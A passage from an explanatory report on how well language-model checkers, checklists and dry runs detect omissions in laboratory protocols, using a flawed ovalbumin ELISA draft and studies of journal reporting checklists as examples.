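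| Notes with an omission before the check | After no flag, plain judge | After no flag, pipeline | After no flag, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 86% |

A checker with the pipeline's false-alarm rate would have to detect 89% of omissions to cut an unflagged note's chance of having an omission from 50% to 10%. The pipeline does slightly better on critical omissions alone than on all omissions. If half of the notes lacked a critical fact and the others were complete, 38% of the notes the pipeline left unflagged would lack one, compared with 30% for the single prompt.

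A flag is much more informative than a missing flag. If half of the notes have an omission, about 90% of those the pipeline flags have one, as do 86% of those the single prompt flags. People should take these flags seriously but shouldn't treat a missing flag as approval. That is hard in practice because "no problems found" looks like approval, and a busy reviewer may spend less time on the text after seeing it.

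The share of lab protocols with omissions could be high before any checking. All 193 published experiments lacked something by the strict standard of the cancer replication project. If nine protocols in ten have an omission that matters, the chance that a protocol has one would still be close to 90% after a checker as good as the pipeline reported nothing.

### From clinical notes to protocols

The judges in Fox and colleagues' study always had a transcript that contained the missing fact. A protocol may have an equivalent source. For example, if a model has turned a kit manual into commands for a robot, a checker can list the manual's steps and look for each one among the commands. The clinical results probably apply fairly directly to this case, although the checker can't detect an omission if the manual leaves out the same thing.

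A newly written protocol has no such source. The checker has to work out what the experiment needs, which Chen and colleagues found harder than judging items one at a time. This may not matter much for a routine ELISA, since a current model was probably trained on many protocols that include a blocking step. For an unusual experiment, the checker's list of requirements could have the same gap as the draft. Every design for the light-producing experiment lacked the same control, and a list of required constructs written by the same models might well have lacked it too.

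Detecting wrong content depends less on having a source. Fox and colleagues ran their best plain judge, without a transcript, on medical texts containing errors that physicians had labelled. It still rated the text with the error below the corrected version 83% of the time, with a tie again counting as half. A model can often recognise a false statement from general knowledge. If it is worse at recognising omissions without a source, the gap between detecting errors and detecting omissions could be larger in new protocols than in clinical notes.

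Unlike the statements in most clinical notes, however, the steps in a protocol depend on one another. A note that leaves out an allergy can still make sense, but a missing protocol step can leave a later step without something it needs. A model can check what each step needs and which earlier step provides it. This turns a question about absence into a series of questions about text that is present, much as the fact list does for clinical notes. It also resembles the word-rule task, where reasoning nearly closed the gap because the model could apply one rule repeatedly.

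Most models in the LabCompiler test recognised deleted steps fairly well, perhaps because a later step always depended on the deleted one. But every protocol in that test had an error. BioPRM's test also included sound protocols, and there unmet preconditions were the hardest type of error. Dependencies probably make some omissions easier to find while still leaving omissions harder to find than errors in what is written.

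They also help only if the model has learned what each step needs, for example, that the detection antibody needs a blocked plate. Asking what a step needs is still narrower than asking whether anything is missing, because the antibody's name prompts the model to recall how antibodies behave on plastic.

By this reasoning, models should be best at finding omitted steps that later steps obviously rely on, and worst at finding omitted controls and waste instructions, which no later step needs. A protocol that omits blank wells can still be internally consistent, as can a clinical note that omits a patient's allergy. The LabCompiler test can't confirm this prediction, because it excluded deletions that left the later steps intact. Researchers could test it by removing a coating step from some protocols and the blanks from others, mixing in complete protocols, and asking a model whether anything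 is missing.

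## Ways to make absences visible

A checklist can help a human reviewer in much the same way that asking what each step needs can help a model. It replaces "Is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "Which step blocks the plate?" For each question, the reviewer either finds the step or discovers that it is missing. Lists of facts helped language models check clinical notes, but a reviewer who relies on a list finds only the omissions it covers.

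### Two lists for the ovalbumin draft

Suppose a reviewer has two lists, one for any bench protocol and one only for sandwich ELISAs, compiled from kit manuals. The table shows which of the draft's five omissions the reviewer would catch with each list.

| Missing from the draft | General list | ELISA list |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation temperature in step 5 | Yes: "What is the temperature of each incubation?" | Yes |
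| Disposal of the acid | Yes: "Where does everything left over go?" | Only if the manuals cover waste |
| Blank wells | Perhaps: "What are the controls?" | Yes: "Which wells get every reagent but no sample?" |
| A warning about drying | Perhaps: "Where would a delay do damage?" | Yes: "How do the wells stay wet after the last wash?" |
| A blocking step | No | Yes: "Which step blocks the plate?" |

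A reviewer who knows nothing about ELISA could find the missing temperature, because every incubation needs one. The general question about controls is less reliable. The standards serve partly as a control, so a reviewer could answer "seven ovalbumin standards" and move on. The question about delays helps only a reviewer who already suspects that empty wells are a problem. No general question leads to the blocking step, because most laboratory protocols don't include blocking.

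Both lists would miss some gaps. Neither gives the number of minutes the wells can stand empty in a particular room. An ELISA list written for blood samples might not include an egg-free food extract with added ovalbumin, which shows whether the food itself interferes with the test. And no list includes a condition that nobody knows is important, as was the case with stirring speed for the two breast-tissue groups.

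The wording of a checklist item can also hide an omission. *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, which revised a widely used checklist for reports of randomised trials, explains that one item in the 2001 version covered both who could take part in a trial and where the researchers collected the data. An author could enter a page number for that item even if the paper described only the participants. The 2010 version splits such items into parts.

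The ovalbumin draft would cause the same problem, because a reviewer asked "Does the protocol give incubation temperatures?" could easily answer yes after seeing the one in step 3. The reviewer needs to answer separately for each incubation and give a step number each time. Requiring a step number also helps the reviewer notice when a protocol lists blocking buffer among the materials but never uses it.

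### A general list drawn from 530 protocols

The 17-element guideline by Giraldo and colleagues is a general list of this kind. To build it, a team member with more than ten years of laboratory experience read 455 published protocols and 75 unpublished ones from four laboratories at the International Center for Tropical Agriculture. She noted the kinds of information they contained and compared these with journals' instructions and with reporting standards for particular types of experiment. The sample was uneven, since 267 of the 530 protocols came from one journal, *Cold Spring Harbor Protocols*.

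Nineteen biologists at the centre discussed the first draft, and an anonymous online survey followed. At a final meeting, 23 participants decided to keep all the items that most respondents hadn't thought necessary, reasoning that an item's importance doesn't depend on its popularity. But the team removed one entry, the primers for PCR, because it applied to a single technique and belonged in a specialist list. The same reasoning would exclude a blocking step from the guideline.

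A reviewer who checked the ovalbumin draft against the 17 elements would find the missing temperature, and the entries for critical steps and timing might prompt them to add a warning about drying. The reviewer would not notice the missing blank wells or acid disposal instructions, because the guideline covers neither controls nor waste disposal.

Telling authors what to include doesn't ensure that they include it. The journal *BioTechniques* required authors to mark critical steps and pause points and to provide troubleshooting advice. Giraldo and colleagues examined seven of its protocols and found such alerts in only one and troubleshooting advice in only one. Seven protocols are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but larger studies of checklists have found similar problems.

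### Do checklists lead to fuller texts?

The best evidence comes from journals that ask authors to complete checklists about animal experiments. This evidence is about research papers, so it applies to laboratory protocols only by analogy.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a checklist based on ARRIVE, a guideline for reporting animal research. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. Authors in one group received an email asking them to complete the checklist and give the page number for each item. The other manuscripts went through the usual process. The authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the study. Trained assessors then scored the 672 accepted papers without knowing which group each came from.

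No paper in either group met all 38 items. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. The only statistically significant improvement was in describing conditions such as lighting, food and water, which rose from 52% to 74% of papers.

Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a filled-in checklist, but these papers were hardly more complete than the group as a whole. Only 23 of the 301 met the item on how the researchers chose the number of animals. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could fill in the checklist without changing the paper.

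Other evidence suggests that authors can fill in checklists incorrectly for their own papers. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*, compared submitted checklists with the published trials. According to a later evaluation of the *Nature* journals' checklist, the submitted checklist matched the published trial for only one of six studies.

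That evaluation, *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), has more encouraging results. From May 2013, the *Nature* journals required authors to complete a checklist when revising papers. The researchers compared papers from before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar topics in other journals. They looked mainly at four items: randomisation, blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals received which treatment), sample size calculation, and exclusion of animals from the analysis. Among papers on live animals, the number that addressed all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189, or 16%. In the other journals, the number was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

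An author could satisfy an item by stating that they had *not* taken the measure, so the table separates papers that reported taking it from those that addressed it in any way.

| Measure | Reported, before | Reported, after | Addressed in any way, before | Addressed in any way, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | 4% | 23% | 6% | 63% |
| Sample-size calculation | 2% | 15% | 4% | 64% |
| Method of randomisation | 2% | 11% | 10% | 68% |

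Much of the improvement therefore came from authors admitting omissions. That is still useful, because a reader who sees "we did not use blinding" can object. A protocol could do the same with a line such as "No blocking step, because the plates arrive blocked." The reviewer has a statement to check, and a user with unblocked plates knows the protocol doesn't apply.

The two studies disagree partly because meeting 38 items is much harder than meeting four. But Hair and colleagues also reported results for the same four items. Only 0.9% of papers in the checklist group addressed them all, compared with 1.5% of the others.

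A more likely explanation is that the *Nature* journals' staff worked with authors on the checklist, while *PLOS ONE* only requested it. Hair and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial in which using reporting guidelines during peer review improved papers significantly. But the *Nature* study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the journals could have contributed. A general rise in awareness is a less likely cause. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* reports that *Nature* papers' automated scores improved by nearly two points over a few years. Scores for papers in *PNAS*, which had published several calls for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

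The *Nature* checklist had much less effect on reports of laboratory work without live animals, which is closer to an ELISA. Papers that addressed all four items rose from 0 of 159 to 6 of 182. Reporting improved more on one item specific to cell culture, with the share of papers that reported recently testing their cell lines for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant, rising from 1% to 26%.

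### Checking a protocol against its own plan

Qiu and colleagues' robotic cell-culture system makes a new list for every protocol. A language model sorts the contents of one main source under five headings: operations, materials, recipes, timing and troubleshooting. It then uses these to build a plan in which each step has an identifier and a link to the source. A rule-based checker called Critic compares the finished text with this plan to find missing, repeated, unknown or reordered steps and mismatched numbers.

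If the plan includes a blocking step that the text omits, Critic will find an identifier with no text attached. This check requires no knowledge of antibodies or plastic, so it should be as reliable for an obscure method as for a routine one.

But if the plan also lacks the blocking step, the text matches the plan and passes. The source may never mention blocking, it may have used pre-blocked plates, or the planning model may have overlooked a sentence. The plan is supposed to include necessary prerequisites, so the model might add a step that the source leaves out, but only if it knows the step is needed. The list was meant to avoid relying on that knowledge. Controls and waste have no separate heading, so they are probably more likely than ordinary steps to drop out before Critic runs.

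Qiu and colleagues compared their system with FlashRAG, a simpler way of having models write from retrieved documents. Across 47 tasks, their system's average scores were 14.5% to 20.9% higher, depending on the language model. In one example, it specified 5% oxygen for the first ten days of a culture and 20% afterwards, while FlashRAG gave neither figure. Planning therefore seems to help models keep details from the source. The scoring checklist came from the user's request and the same source article, so the scores can't show whether planning also fills gaps in the source. The scores also apply to the whole system, so they don't show how many omissions Critic caught.

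A second plan from a different source would help reveal missing steps if the two sources had different gaps. If each source has a one-in-five chance of lacking a particular step, and the gaps are independent, both will lack it one time in 25. The real figure is probably higher, because authors in the same field copy methods from one another and share habits. Comparing two plans would also raise false alarms when two good methods differ, for example in the number of blocking solutions.

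### Three ways to look beyond the list

Reviewers can also write their own list before reading, make the model state its assumptions, or have an outsider rehearse the protocol. Each method is supported by reasoning and by evidence from other tasks, but not by a trial on laboratory protocols. The table shows what each would probably reveal in the ovalbumin draft.

| Measure | Likely to expose | Likely to miss |
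|---|---|---|
| The reviewer lists the expected steps and controls first | The blocking step and the blank wells | Anything the reviewer forgets, perhaps the acid waste |
| The model states its assumptions and asks questions | The temperature in step 5, and whether the plates arrive blocked | Anything the model doesn't realise it has assumed |
| An outsider does a dry run | The temperature, the delay before the substrate, and the acid left in the plate | The blocking step and the blank wells |

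Reviewers can list what a protocol should include before they read the draft, because the draft will influence what they think of. People who saw an incomplete diagram of reasons why a car might not start gave too little weight to the missing causes. A reviewer who writes "coat, block, sample, detection antibody, substrate, blanks, standards" before opening the ovalbumin draft avoids this influence. Writing the list might take five minutes for a routine assay.

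The reviewer's list will still reflect the reviewer's habits. Someone who has blocked hundreds of plates might write only "prepare the plate" and then accept the coating step as preparation, even if the blocking step is missing. Writing the list for a new student would help, as would having two people from different laboratories each write one. Researchers could easily test whether lists help by giving the same damaged protocols to two groups of reviewers, having only one group write lists first, and comparing the omissions found and the false alarms.

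**Stating assumptions.** If a protocol states its assumptions, a reviewer can judge what it omitted. "I have assumed bare plates" takes a second to read, and a user whose plates arrive coated can correct it immediately. In the cloning task where every design lacked the same control, several systems mentioned the effect the control would have measured but assumed it was constant. If they had listed that assumption, a reviewer would have had a reason to ask how they knew.

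Models can be good at leaving unknown values open when the format requires it. Qiu and colleagues scored two models on this as they converted protocol steps into robot actions. Across 47 steps with unknown information, the models averaged 98 and 96 out of 100. But these gaps were in actions the models had already planned, such as a liquid transfer without a volume, and marking unknown values can't reveal a step that a model left out entirely, such as blocking.

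Asking questions does more than stating assumptions because the answers can change the protocol before the model writes it, but it also takes more of the user's time. It makes sense for the model to ask only when different answers would lead to different steps, and to state the rest as assumptions. For example, it should ask whether the plates arrive blocked, but not whether the temperature is 22 °C or 23 °C.

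In a **dry run**, someone follows the protocol at the bench without doing the real experiment, for example by using water and skipping the waiting times. Giraldo and colleagues include a related role in their guideline, the "laboratory-validation scientist", who confirms that other people can follow the process, but they don't measure how many gaps such a person finds. The closest evidence comes from the attempt to repeat published cancer experiments, where writing a usable protocol revealed gaps in every method.

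An outsider rehearsing the ovalbumin draft with water would have to choose a temperature at step 5. After the last wash, they would find that nobody had prepared the substrate, and could time how long the wells stood empty. After step 9, they would have a full plate and no instructions for emptying it. But the rehearsal wouldn't reveal a missing blocking step, because water doesn't develop colour. Simulated robot runs have the same limitation, since they can reveal a closed lid but not a ruined measurement.

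The dry run will reveal different omissions depending on which outsider does it. An experienced technician would probably notice that the draft has no blocking step, but would set the incubator to 22 °C without mentioning that the draft gives no temperature. A new student would ask about the temperature but wouldn't notice that the blocking step was missing. Both should write down every decision they made that the protocol didn't specify. Otherwise the technician will finish the run and report that everything was clear.

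### What the extra checks cost

Each item added to a checklist creates another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks an item as missing 2% of the time, independently for each item. A sound protocol then has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm with a ten-item list and a 55% chance with a 40-item list. A short list of items whose omission could spoil the result or hurt someone may therefore be more useful than a complete one.

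Reviewers also interpret some items differently. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, trained assessors almost always agreed on whether a paper's title named the species, but they agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether the paper stated its unit of analysis. Hair and colleagues recommend testing this agreement while developing a guideline, and generally using fewer items. A laboratory could have two people apply its list to the same three protocols and rewrite any item on which they disagree.

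Checklists take time even when they change little. In the same trial, manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six for the others. A laboratory checking its own protocols should be much faster, but a dry run of an ELISA could still take someone a morning.

The protocol also grows longer if every answer goes into it. A technician in the middle of an assay doesn't need 15 lines explaining which controls the author considered and rejected. Those answers could go in a separate review record, leaving in the protocol only what the technician must do or avoid. The note that the plates arrive blocked should stay in the protocol, because without it the protocol fails if the laboratory changes supplier.

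A list omits whatever its writers forgot, and this drawback is the hardest to reduce. The biologists who helped with the 17-element guideline added the disposable items that the journals had overlooked, but the final version still lacked controls and waste disposal. A list built from existing protocols tends to repeat their gaps, just as a plan repeats those of its source.

Laboratories can improve a checklist by adding an item whenever someone has to stop and ask a question while following a protocol. Over time, this should cover most of the gaps that interrupt a run. It won't catch omissions that don't prompt a question, such as missing waste disposal instructions when people pour the plate's contents down the sink without asking, or missing blank wells when the readings look reasonable. Someone has to look for those deliberately, for instance by asking the people who empty the waste containers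 what they find in them.
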